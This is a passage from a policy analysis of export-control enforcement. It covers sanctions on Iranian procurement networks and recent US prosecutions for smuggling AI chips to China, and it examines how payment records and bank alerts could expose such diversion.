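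Secrecy can also make a later trial harder. According to the Belfer Center, German prosecutors had to drop serious charges against Gotthard Lerch, an engineer in the Khan network, because the CIA and British intelligence wouldn't share what they knew. Investigators who may want a conviction therefore need bank records or other evidence they can show in court.

American investigators have sometimes avoided requesting information from foreign financial intelligence units because somebody there might warn the target. More than a dozen American offices work on these cases, and a designation by one can alert a suspect whom another is preparing to lure abroad. A coordination centre exists to prevent such conflicts, but the Belfer Center considered its scope and funding too limited.

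### Do designations reduce procurement?

The evidence consists mainly of case histories, which show how a network adapted better than they show how much its purchases fell. They probably make designations look less effective than they are, because traders who quietly give up after being designated are seldom studied.

The clearest example of a network changing names is Emily Liu's. Liu, a Chinese trader, supplied electronics to Iran's military, and OFAC designated her and three of her companies in 2017. Two of the companies, both registered through a Hong Kong company secretary in Room 1605A of an office block, then dissolved. The Wisconsin Project's *A New Game of Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that the network went on working with company secretaries in neighbouring rooms. American prosecutors revealed the network's full extent only in 2024. They allege that it had obtained thousands of American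 components since 2007.

The Commerce Department has responded by listing 18 addresses in Hong Kong and one in Turkey. Exporters now need a licence to send any item under the department's controls to these addresses, whichever company is there. Company secretaries therefore have a reason to turn away suspect customers, because one bad client could harm all the others at the same address. But Emily Liu's network can move to a secretary whose address isn't on the list.

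Designation did more harm to Islamic Republic of Iran Shipping Lines (IRISL), the state shipping company. According to the Arms Control Association, IRISL lost its insurance at Lloyd's of London, then was dropped by a Bermuda insurer and had to use an insurer created by the Iranian government. The European Union didn't accept that insurer's cover and closed its ports to IRISL's ships. Some creditors had ships detained because IRISL couldn't transmit its mortgage payments.

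The New York County District Attorney (2011) charged several of IRISL's front companies with moving more than $60 million through New York correspondent accounts. When OFAC listed those companies, IRISL set up new ones in Panama, which OFAC also traced and listed. But a shipping line can't replace its fleet as easily as its shell companies. Lee's network, which had a factory to keep running, could start again more easily than IRISL but less easily than a trader who needs only a rented address.

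This suggests that designations hurt most when the target owns something expensive or depends on reputable partners. Designations may also raise prices, since a new middleman will want to be paid for the risk. The published cases contain too few comparable prices to estimate the increase.

The record is worse if the aim is to stop a weapons programme. Brewer wrote in 2018 that sanctions on North Korea "appear to have failed", because economic strain had neither delayed nor deterred its weapons development. Iran still buys on a large scale. On 10 June 2026 OFAC designated 11 people and companies, most of them in China and Hong Kong, over Iranian weapons procurement (Al-Monitor, *US hits China- and Hong Kong-based entities with sanctions over Iran weapons*, 2026). Iranian customs data shows about 1,300 air shipments of drone and missile components from China to Iran's Defence Ministry in the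 first half of the year (The Times of Israel, *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year*).

Those figures show that years of listings before June left the main route open, but not what Iran would have bought without sanctions. The June designations had less than three weeks to affect the figures, and a war had increased Iran's need for parts.

### Objections to acting alone

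China rejected the charges against Lee, and its foreign ministry objected to the United States using domestic law to punish Chinese companies unilaterally, according to RFE/RL. Allies have made similar complaints. In 1982 France ordered its companies to ignore American restrictions on a Soviet gas pipeline, and President Reagan eventually withdrew the parts that applied abroad.

*Going it Alone* (Arnold and Salisbury, 2019) argues that unilateral US enforcement can disrupt networks but gives other countries less reason to implement resolution 1540 themselves. It also acknowledges that the United States acts alone partly because others have implemented the resolution so unevenly. US pressure has sometimes prompted countries to act, however. The Emirates adopted an export-control law in 2007 and Malaysia did so in 2010, both after the United States threatened them with sanctions, although such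 laws are easier to pass than to enforce.

Seizures from correspondent accounts are especially contentious because they take money from a bank that may have done nothing wrong. *Solving the Jurisdictional Conundrum* (Arnold 2018) describes them as a way around countries that can't or won't help, but one with political and legal consequences. The case has to be serious enough to justify a seizure, but small enough not to provoke retaliation against American business. Lee was a convenient target because he was supplying Iran. China would be much less likely to give up someone who bought for its own military.

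Lawful customers can suffer as well. A bank that earns a few hundred dollars a year from a small trading company may close the account rather than pay an analyst to investigate it. Listing addresses carries a similar risk, because more than 1,400 companies were based at the first 16 addresses the Commerce Department listed. Supporters can reply that a precise listing reduces the guesswork, and that the Commerce Department requires a licence for shipments to these addresses but doesn't ban them. That is a fair defence of designating a known front, but a weaker one of Section 311, which affects every customer of the bank.

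The Belfer Center also warned that heavy use of these powers encourages countries and companies to reduce their exposure to the United States. The yuan payments for Iranian oil, and Russian-built networks such as A7, show that alternatives exist. So far they haven't replaced the dollar, as the flow of suspected Iranian money through American banks seems to have hardly changed since 2024. Suppliers of specialised equipment often want dollars or euros, and even Lee's old company accepted payments from New York six years after the seizure.

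Those totals understate the risk to investigators. If a supplier starts taking yuan from one sanctioned buyer, it may offer the same terms to its other customers. American banks would then no longer record any of the supplier's business, including payments nobody had yet thought to look for.

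## What payment records showed in AI chip smuggling cases

Most of the people accused of smuggling AI chips from the United States to China paid US suppliers in dollars, so American banks have records of the purchases. Those records don't show whether a purchase was legal. That depends on the chip, its real destination and the date, which matters because the US government has changed its export rules several times.

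### Which sales needed a licence

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China, including Hong Kong. The requirement covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, and later the H200. BIS normally refused applications. The same chips could generally go to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand without a licence if the exporter had no reason to think they would continue to China. A sale inside the United States needed no licence either. A smuggler could therefore avoid the licensing system by telling the supplier that the user was in Southeast Asia or the United States.

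The Biden administration tried to close part of this gap in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up licensing worldwide. In May, days before the main requirements were due to apply, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule.

| Period | Export to China | Export to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to January 2026 | Licence needed; BIS normally refuses | Generally no licence |
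| January to November 2026 | Licence needed; BIS decides case by case for chips up to about the H200's level | Generally no licence |
| Since 19 November 2026 | Licence needed | Licence needed, unless the user or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States |

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The next month, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licence applications for those sales, but exporters still had to apply, and the change didn't cover Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300. According to The Wire China, the Justice Department revealed a case over smuggled chips, including many H200s, on the day of Trump's announcement. The new policy doesn't excuse those exports, because the exporters needed a licence at the time and didn't have one.

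The policy makes a bank's task harder. In 2025, a bank that knew a Chinese company was paying for H200s could be fairly sure something was wrong. Since January 2026, the same payment may be for a licensed sale, so the bank has to ask for the licence to find out.

The November 2026 rule covers intermediate countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for Indonesia and Brazil as well as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Sales to users headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report them.

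The rule also covers renting. An exporter needs a licence to export chips to any country if it knows that a data centre there will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", its measure of a chip's computing power. About 760 H100s would reach that limit. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements contestable.

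All the smuggling cases below began under the older rules. An exporter who declares Malaysia as the destination must now name the user in an application, so BIS can check before the chips leave. But a front company that claims to be buying for an American user still doesn't have to apply.

### The cases and their payments

The best-established facts come from guilty pleas by Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu, his company Hao Global, and Willy Sun, a broker who worked with employees of the server maker Super Micro. Most of the rest comes from prosecutors' allegations.

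| Case | Who paid | Who received the money | Declared user or destination | Sums and quantities | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore fraud case | Not given | Server suppliers | Users in Singapore; the servers went to Malaysia | Servers worth about $390 million | Three men charged, February 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, California | Companies in Hong Kong and China | ALX | Freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia | At least 21 shipments; one payment of $1 million | Two people charged, August 2025 |
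| Hao Global, Texas | Two Chinese companies, through intermediaries | Hao Global | An American user, then one in Thailand | Over $50 million from China; at least $160 million of chips | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty, October 2025; two other men pleaded not guilty |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Senders in China | The accused group | False destinations; the route ran through Malaysia and Thailand | Over $3.89 million from China | Four people charged, November 2025 |
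| Super Micro | "Company-1", in Southeast Asia | Super Micro | Company-1 | About $2.5 billion of servers bought; at least $510 million diverted | Sun pleaded guilty, October 2026; one man pleaded not guilty; one is at large |
| Taiwan | Not given | Not given | Not given | 130 servers, of which 74 allegedly reached China | Nine people charged, August 2026 |
| EarthMade Computer, California | Two shipping companies in Malaysia | EarthMade | Users in permitted countries | Over $176 million received; over $300 million of servers | Owner arrested, October 2026 |

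American prosecutors also brought a case in 2026 over servers valued at about $170 million, but that figure doesn't show who paid for them.

The sums in the table measure different things. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, totals the Janford, Hao Global, Super Micro and EarthMade cases at about $974 million. That figure combines wire transfers to Janford's group with the value of goods in the other three cases, including goods that never left the United States. The payments prosecutors have quantified in the Janford, Hao Global and EarthMade cases total about $230 million.

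### Money from China, goods to Singapore

The ALX case has the clearest mismatch between payer and consignee. According to the Justice Department's August 2025 announcement, ALX shipped to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia but received no payment from them. Companies in Hong Kong and China paid instead, including one in China that sent $1 million in January 2024.

This is good evidence, though not proof, that the freight companies weren't the real customers. A multinational may buy equipment for a Singapore office and pay from Hong Kong, but a company with 21 such shipments would have to explain why none of the recipients ever paid.

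No bank would have seen this mismatch in its own records. ALX's bank could see who was paying, but ALX named the consignees in its export filings to the US government. An investigator had to compare the two sets of records.

With Janford Realtor, the mismatch was between the company's name and its business. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes it as a front that never took part in a property deal. Two of the accused, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned the company. A third, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied chips through his electronics business in Alabama.

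Janford's name may have made the incoming money look less suspicious, because Chinese buyers invest in Florida property and an estate agent there might well receive transfers from China. Payments from Janford to an electronics dealer would have been harder to explain. The published charges don't specify which accounts the $3.89 million passed through, so it isn't clear whether any one bank could have seen both the incoming transfers and the payments to the dealer.

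The group allegedly exported 400 A100s to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. If the whole $3.89 million was for those chips, the price was about $9,700 each. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, of 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s.

### Hao Global, deal by deal

Hao Global's payments are the best documented. Dennis reports that prosecutor Nicholas Ganjei called the company "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources". Hsu used it to order more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo's American business for around $160 million. The Wire China reconstructed the deals from court documents and reported that two Chinese companies paid Hsu through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan.

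The first order, in October 2024, was for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight chips. They cost $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. An international courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

The second order left a clearer trail:

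1. On 15 January 2025 Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong, wired Hao Global $1.5 million.
2. On 17 January Hsu paid Lenovo $1.5 million as a deposit on 300 baseboards. The full price was $55.6 million.
3. Hsu told Lenovo that the user was an AI company in Thailand.
4. In February he tried to export the first 32 boards through Atlanta, where BIS agents detained them.

The buyer, Hao Global, was in Texas, the payer was in Hong Kong and the supposed user was in Thailand. Hao Global's bank could see a sum arrive from a logistics company and the same sum leave for a computer maker two days later. This pattern is typical of a shell company, but a legitimate broker who needs a customer's deposit before ordering would move money the same way.

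Lenovo's bank saw only a Texas company paying a supplier in North Carolina. Lenovo knew about the Thai user but, as far as the published papers show, didn't know about the money from Hong Kong. It described the deal as "a standard U.S. domestic sale" in which the customer had falsified its identity and paperwork. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, questioned whether Lenovo should have checked more carefully. Lenovo could reasonably have asked Hsu who was funding a $55.6 million order, although he could have lied about that too.

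Hong Kong's company register lists a person named Wang Lei as Fortune Global's sole owner. But the registration for Fortune Global's website used an email address from Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen, and one of Fortune Global's suppliers called Fortune Global a Shengda subsidiary in regulatory filings. The Wire China concluded from these and other clues that Shengda controlled the company. Shengda didn't respond to the publication's questions, and Fortune Global's website soon went offline.

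The Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* reports more than $50 million in wire transfers from China, less than a third of the chips' $160 million value. That value includes attempted exports, and Hsu may have paid only deposits on some of those. Other money may have come from accounts outside mainland China. An investigator who counted only transfers from China could have badly underestimated the size of the scheme.

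### Shipping companies that bought servers

Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade, allegedly bought servers in the United States and sent them through Malaysia and Singapore to China in 2023 and 2024. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that two shipping companies in Malaysia paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. In one transaction, Lui ordered 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped to Kuala Lumpur. Because the payers were also in Malaysia, the case lacks the usual mismatch between the countries of payment and delivery.

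A bank that compared the payer's country with the destination would have found no mismatch, because both were Malaysia. But the payers' spending was odd for shipping companies, which normally earn money by carrying other people's goods. These two were paying an average of almost $18 million a month for servers. Some logistics companies do buy goods for clients, so EarthMade's bank would have needed to know who the client was.

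Fortune Global was a logistics company too, and ALX sent its goods to freight companies. Freight companies are convenient fronts because their legitimate business is receiving and shipping other people's goods every day. For the same reason, an unexplained purchase by a freight company is a better sign of smuggling than an unexplained delivery to one.

EarthMade would have looked like an ordinary customer to its bank. It advertised Super Micro servers and Nvidia products on its website, so large payments for servers fit its business. Paperwork listing Malaysia or Singapore as the destination also appeared valid when the goods shipped, because exports to those countries did not require a licence at the time (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026).

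It is unclear who ended up using the servers. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), an FBI official claims that Lui sold the technology to "the Chinese government". According to Kovar, the 27 servers went to "a China-based buyer", which could also be a private company. The payments from Malaysia don't settle the question, because the published account traces the money back only to the shipping companies and doesn't identify who funded them.

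### The largest buyer had a real business

In March 2026, prosecutors announced charges against Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw, the company's Taiwan general manager Steven Chang, and Willy Sun. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes how the accused had executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro delivered the servers through Taiwan, and a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Prosecutors didn't charge Super Micro, which says the accused deceived it.

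Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers sold between late April and mid-May 2025 alone went to China. The buyers may have been hurrying because the AI Diffusion Rule's main requirements were due to apply from 15 May.

Company-1 was both the payer and the declared user, so the names and countries on the payment matched those on the order. NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Company-1's payments passed through financial institutions in New York. A correspondent bank there would have seen a technology company paying a server maker for servers.

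Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and named Alibaba among the final customers. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Alibaba denied any business relationship with Super Micro or OBON and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres (The Star, *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, 2026).

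If Bloomberg is right, the buyer had a good reason to order such equipment. OBON had created Siam AI, a Thai cloud-computing company that Quartz (2026) reports was the first in the country to gain an official status from Nvidia. A bank that looked up OBON would have found press coverage and a real AI business.

The size of the orders was harder to explain. OBON said in 2024 that it would install Nvidia servers in a small data centre in Bangkok. $2.5 billion would buy nearly 9,000 servers at about $280,000 each, the price in EarthMade's order. A server with eight H100s needs roughly 10 kilowatts, so 9,000 of them would draw about 90 megawatts before cooling, far more than a small data centre could supply. This estimate is rough because models and prices vary, but a bank or supplier could have made it from public information.

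According to NonPro Archive, Chang allegedly helped produce false leases showing that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. A bank that asked for proof of capacity might have received those leases, and somebody would have had to contact the landlord or check the electricity supply to test them.

A real business also makes it harder to tell which purchases were illicit. Prosecutors don't claim that all $2.5 billion of servers went to China, and some may have stayed in Southeast Asia. Payments for the servers that stayed would look exactly like payments for the diverted ones. An investigator would need serial numbers and shipping records, or payments from Chinese customers to Company-1, to tell them apart. The published accounts of the indictment mention no such payments.

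Looking for signs of a shell company would have helped in the Janford and Hao Global cases, but not in the EarthMade case or with Super Micro's much larger sales to Company-1. Grunewald thinks many smugglers are opportunists who realise that reselling chips is profitable, and that some of them have legitimate trading companies.

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, described a senior Nvidia manager as the "central figure" in a scheme involving 130 servers with B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Super Micro employees were among the nine people charged. Insiders know what a supplier's compliance staff will ask about a buyer's funds, so they can choose a buyer with a convincing explanation.

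### How the investigations began

Only two of the cases have a reasonably clear public starting point, and both began with a tip. Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the authorities had acted on an anonymous tip. The accused were charged with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use the servers.

In the Hao Global case, a tip exposed the second half of the scheme. After the Atlanta detention, the smugglers sent chips to warehouses around New York. Workers there, allegedly directed by Fanyue Gong, who owned an IT company, covered Nvidia's labels with the made-up brand name "SANDKYAN". In early May 2025, agents "received information" about pallets of chips at a New Jersey warehouse. Court papers don't identify the source, but it was probably a person who had seen or heard about the goods, since a payment record wouldn't show where the pallets were.

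It is less clear why BIS stopped the shipment in Atlanta three months earlier. The agents may have noticed a problem in the export papers, or they may already have been watching Hsu. Fortune Global had wired its $1.5 million only weeks before, but nothing published indicates that anyone reported the transfer.

The first known suspicions in the Super Micro case came from inside the company. As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. In August 2025, the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at Company-1's storage site. Prosecutors allege these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China.

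Within days BIS ordered a halt to all shipments to the buyer, according to Quartz. BIS hasn't publicly explained why. It then arranged its own inspection. On 18 December 2025, before the inspectors came, a security camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummy servers. A jury may find that recording more persuasive than the payment records, which show that Company-1 bought the servers but not where they went.

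The published charges don't show what first led investigators to Janford. Investigators had evidently found the group before its last two exports, because they stopped both. The ALX announcement mentions export records and payments but not which came first. In the EarthMade case, one of Lui's alleged accomplices told a Malaysian official that the 27 servers had gone to a buyer in China. The official may have started the inquiry or been helping one already under way. The accounts of the Taiwanese case don't explain how it began.

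None of these accounts identifies a bank as the source of the first lead, but this is weak evidence that banks played no part. Suspicious activity reports are confidential, so an announcement would not mention one even if it had prompted the case. Banks may also have filed reports before the tips in Singapore and New Jersey.

House Democrats have asked for records on an American investigation into suspected chip diversion involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). If Congress publishes the records, they could show what first made officials suspicious.

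### What payments added once a case was open

Payment records have mainly helped prosecutors build cases, partly by supporting separate money laundering charges. Ho faces nine such counts over Janford and Raymond faces seven, and each count carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. Lui is charged with smuggling and with conspiring to launder money.

Payments could also have led investigators to another seller. Two loads bound for the New Jersey warehouse came from a supplier in Massachusetts, not Hsu. If Fortune Global paid that supplier through an American bank, a search for its name could have turned up the transfer. The published papers don't show whether agents found the supplier this way or from the boxes.

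If BIS had told Hao Global's bank about the illegal exports after the Atlanta detention, General Prohibition 10 would have required the bank to stop financing them. That would have alerted Hsu, and investigators might never have learned about the warehouses.

The agents in New Jersey instead obtained a new payment. They quietly removed the chips, and the smugglers thought thieves had taken them. On 20 May 2025 someone connected with Fortune Global offered an undercover agent $1 million to return them. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company, allegedly organised a team to inspect the chips first. After the inspectors compared the relabelled boards with photographs of the Nvidia originals, an associate of the group wired the $1 million to a government-controlled account. Agents detained the chips again the next day, when the smugglers came with three lorries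 to collect them.

This payment was easier to interpret than an ordinary purchase because the agents knew what it was for before it arrived. It connected the sender to the specific boards the inspectors had just examined. It doesn't prove that Yuan knew the chips were going to China. He and Gong have pleaded not guilty.

Sun's bank accounts also came into the case late. Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, while EconoTimes dates the written agreement to 12 November. He must give prosecutors information and testimony on request, and two of his accounts at Taiwan's Taishin Bank are frozen. As a broker who dealt with the Chinese customers, he may be able to explain how they paid Company-1. Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is still at large.

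## Whether payment tracing could expose bulk purchases of AI accelerators

In the chip cases brought so far, payment records mostly helped investigators after they had identified a company by other means. To expose a purchase in time, a bank would have to identify the company on its own. This is easier in some ways for chips than for centrifuge parts, but much harder in others.

### How chips differ from centrifuge parts

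Bulk purchases of AI accelerators involve far larger sums than the payments through Karl Lee's front companies, which averaged about $50,000. A single AI server can cost $280,000. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS working paper (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), cites one smuggler who reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s and another who arranged an order worth $103 million. A small company that suddenly spends that much stands out in its bank's records.

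Buyers also have few suppliers to choose from. Khan's network could order parts from ordinary workshops in several countries, but only a handful of firms can make essential parts of frontier AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging these chips need and that only three companies make their high-bandwidth memory. More firms assemble and sell the finished servers, but the large ones are well known. A bank that sees $20 million going to one of them can guess what the money is for, even if the payment message contains only an invoice number. These sellers usually charge in dollars, so an American bank normally handles the payment.

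The main difficulty is that most of these payments are lawful. An order for 10,000 centrifuges has hardly any innocent explanation, but cloud companies, universities and start-ups buy AI servers every day. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

Chips also keep their value when resold, unlike a rotor made to one customer's drawing. An honest first buyer may sell them to a broker a year later. Investigators would then need to trace the second payment, which may never pass through an American bank. Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal inside China, so the last sales in a smuggling chain can take place fairly openly between Chinese companies.

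A Chinese company can also rent computing power from a data centre abroad. It then pays a regular bill for cloud services, and no chips enter China. American rules generally permitted such rental until November 2026. A bank could see the rental payments, but they would not show which chips the customer was using or how many.

### How many chips are smuggled

Grunewald and Fist estimated the number for 2024 at around 140,000 chips, but thought it could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, published an estimate covering the period through 2025 in *Diversion and resale* (2026), which also reports an estimate by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. The Epoch AI and Zakaria estimates are in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power.

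| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's median estimate would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China and about 3% of the world's. Epoch AI used two methods to reach it. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing and adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each seems to sell, which gave about 700,000.

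The three estimates are only partly independent. Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of their model of the grey market. All three also rely on the same newspaper investigations. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undiscovered. Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% is discovered, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

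Trade statistics offer a separate check. According to a September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs records often differ for harmless reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port, but a gap of more than $3 billion fits the route that American prosecutors describe. It also suggests that some importers declared the servers to Chinese customs.

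Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more than legally sold ones in 2024 and arrived within weeks. If banks had stopped many purchases, buyers would probably have paid more and waited longer.

The Super Micro case and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, account for nearly nine-tenths of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in the diversion cases that Epoch AI lists. According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia could find equipment equal to only about 86,000 at its sites. The allegations about Megaspeed are unproven, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. Both buyers presented themselves as companies with a reason to own thousands of servers, so a bank searching for shell companies would mostly find the smaller cases.

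### The last payment and the money behind it

The chip seller wants dollars in its own account. If the seller is in the United States, an American bank must credit that account, so the bank has a record of who paid. A front company can avoid this final payment only by finding another seller.

The earlier payments leave no such record in the United States unless they pass through it. If a company in Shenzhen buys through a Malaysian trading firm, banks in China and Malaysia hold all the records that would reveal the real customer.

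A front company in the United States exposes more of its funding to American investigators than one abroad does. When Hao Global bought chips from Lenovo, the money for the deposit first came from Hong Kong into an American account, so investigators could obtain records of both that transfer and the deposit. The company's location made its order a convincing domestic one, but if the company had been in Kuala Lumpur, the transfer from Hong Kong would have stayed outside the United States.

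The seller's bank has little reason to ask about the buyer, who isn't its customer. But it could ask the seller whether the name on the payment matches the name on the order. Asking would have exposed the mismatch in the ALX case, but it would not have flagged Super Micro's largest buyer, which ordered and paid in the same name.

Sales outside the United States can be harder to trace. A distributor in Singapore may resell servers from stock to a local company. If both have dollar accounts at the same bank, the bank can move the money from one to the other, and its correspondent in New York won't have a record of the sale. The correspondent will only have a record of the distributor's earlier payment for stock, in which the real buyer doesn't appear.

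### What an alert would be worth

The value of a bank's alerts depends heavily on how rare diversion is. Suppose banks process 50,000 large payments for AI servers in a year, and 200 are for chips that someone will divert. A test that catches 80% of the diversions flags 160 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 49,800 lawful payments, it produces 2,490 false alarms, and only 6% of its 2,650 alerts are correct.

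The bank can then apply a second test to those alerts. If it catches 70% of the diversions among them and again wrongly flags 5% of the lawful payments, 112 diversions and about 125 lawful payments remain, so 47% of the remaining alerts are correct. But together the two tests miss 88 of the 200 diversions.

As with other red flags, the second test helps this much only if it is independent of the first. If the first test screens for newly registered companies, checking whether the buyer's data centre has enough electricity for the servers would be a better second test than counting the buyer's employees.

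| Assumptions | Alerts that are right after one test | After two tests |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 6% | 47% |
| 50 diversions instead of 200 | 2% | 18% |
| 1,500 diversions instead of 200 | 33% | 87% |
| First test gives false alarms for 1% of lawful payments | 24% | 82% |
| Tests overlap, so the second gives false alarms for 30% of the lawful payments that the first picked out | 6% | 13% |

Nobody has published the real numbers. The figure of 1,500 diversions assumes that smuggled chips account for the same share of the payments as they do of the world's AI computing power, which is 3% in Epoch AI's median estimate. The figure could be too high, because smugglers may place fewer and larger orders, or too low, because a few giant cloud companies buy much of the lawful supply and a bank could exclude their payments from the search. The false-alarm rate is just as uncertain. Many lawful AI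 companies are only a few years old and spend far more on servers than they have ever earned, so they may look like fronts.

Even the 6% result would mean examining only about 17 payments for each diversion, compared with 1,250 in the earlier example of general trade payments. The whole banking system would have about ten alerts each working day. The chip trade is small enough for people to check by hand, provided banks can identify the payments for AI servers.

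An accurate alert helps only if the authorities act on it in time. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that an American bank can see the payment, a 0.3 chance that, if so, the bank flags it, and a 0.5 chance that the authorities then act before the chips are out of reach. Tracing would then have a 13.5% chance of exposing a given scheme in time. With ten independent schemes, the chance of exposing at least one in time would be 1 − 0.865¹⁰, or about 77%.

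| Assumptions | One scheme | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 13.5% | 77% |
| Chance of flagging is 0.6 | 27% | 96% |
| Chance of flagging is 0.1 | 4.5% | 37% |
| Chance that the payment is visible is 0.5 | 7.5% | 54% |
| Chance of acting in time is 0.1 | 2.7% | 24% |

The 77% is the chance of exposing at least one of the ten schemes. On average, tracing would expose only 1.35 of them, and the rest would go ahead. If one scheme moves half of all the chips, catching one of the other nine makes little difference to China's supply. The schemes also may not be independent. If all ten buy through the same company and the bank trusts it, the chance of exposing any of them could be as low as 13.5%.

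Repeated payments could improve the odds of detection, but by less than if each payment were an independent chance to catch the buyer, because an analyst who accepted the first payment will probably accept a second one that looks the same. If a front company made five payments and each gave the bank an independent 30% chance of noticing, the chance of at least one flag would be 83%.

Only the first of the three inputs has much basis in the published cases. Most of the accused sellers were American companies, which generally receive money through American banks. The chance that a bank would flag a payment is unknown because banks' reports are confidential. FinCEN could estimate it by checking how many of the companies named in the chip indictments appeared in suspicious activity reports before investigators got their first tip. It could estimate the rate of false alarms by running the same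 check on a sample of lawful server buyers.

Acting in time is probably the weakest step. A bank has 30 days to file a report, while Hsu passed on Fortune Global's $1.5 million within two days. Investigators are also scarce. According to Grunewald and Fist, BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly two in-house Mandarin speakers in May 2024. The White House asked Congress to raise the bureau's budget from $191 million to $313 million for 2026.

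### Should banks police chip sales?

The Commerce Department's case begins with what one of its assistant secretaries said when BIS issued its guidance to banks in 2024: "Every export – every single one – has a related financial transaction" (quoted in WTTL's *BIS Issues GP 10 Guidance to Financial Institutions*). A smuggler can invent a data centre and relabel the boxes, but still has to pay the supplier. There are also far fewer banks than exporters, and governments already supervise banks closely. BIS doesn't expect banks to examine every payment in advance, though critics of the guidance sometimes imply that it asks for more than it does.

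In a 2025 journal article that Fazzi cites, Hilgenstock, Ribakova, Vlasyuk and Guntram Wolff of the Brussels think tank Bruegel propose a broader change, in which governments would enforce export controls by learning from the financial system and using it. The comparison with money laundering is a strong argument for this. Banks once did little to check where their customers' money came from, until laws and large fines forced them to hire people to find out. Chip companies have no comparable incentive. According to Grunewald and Fist, an exporter faces criminal penalties only for a wilful violation, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties on exporters who didn't know of one. Companies therefore check only as much as they need to avoid legal trouble.

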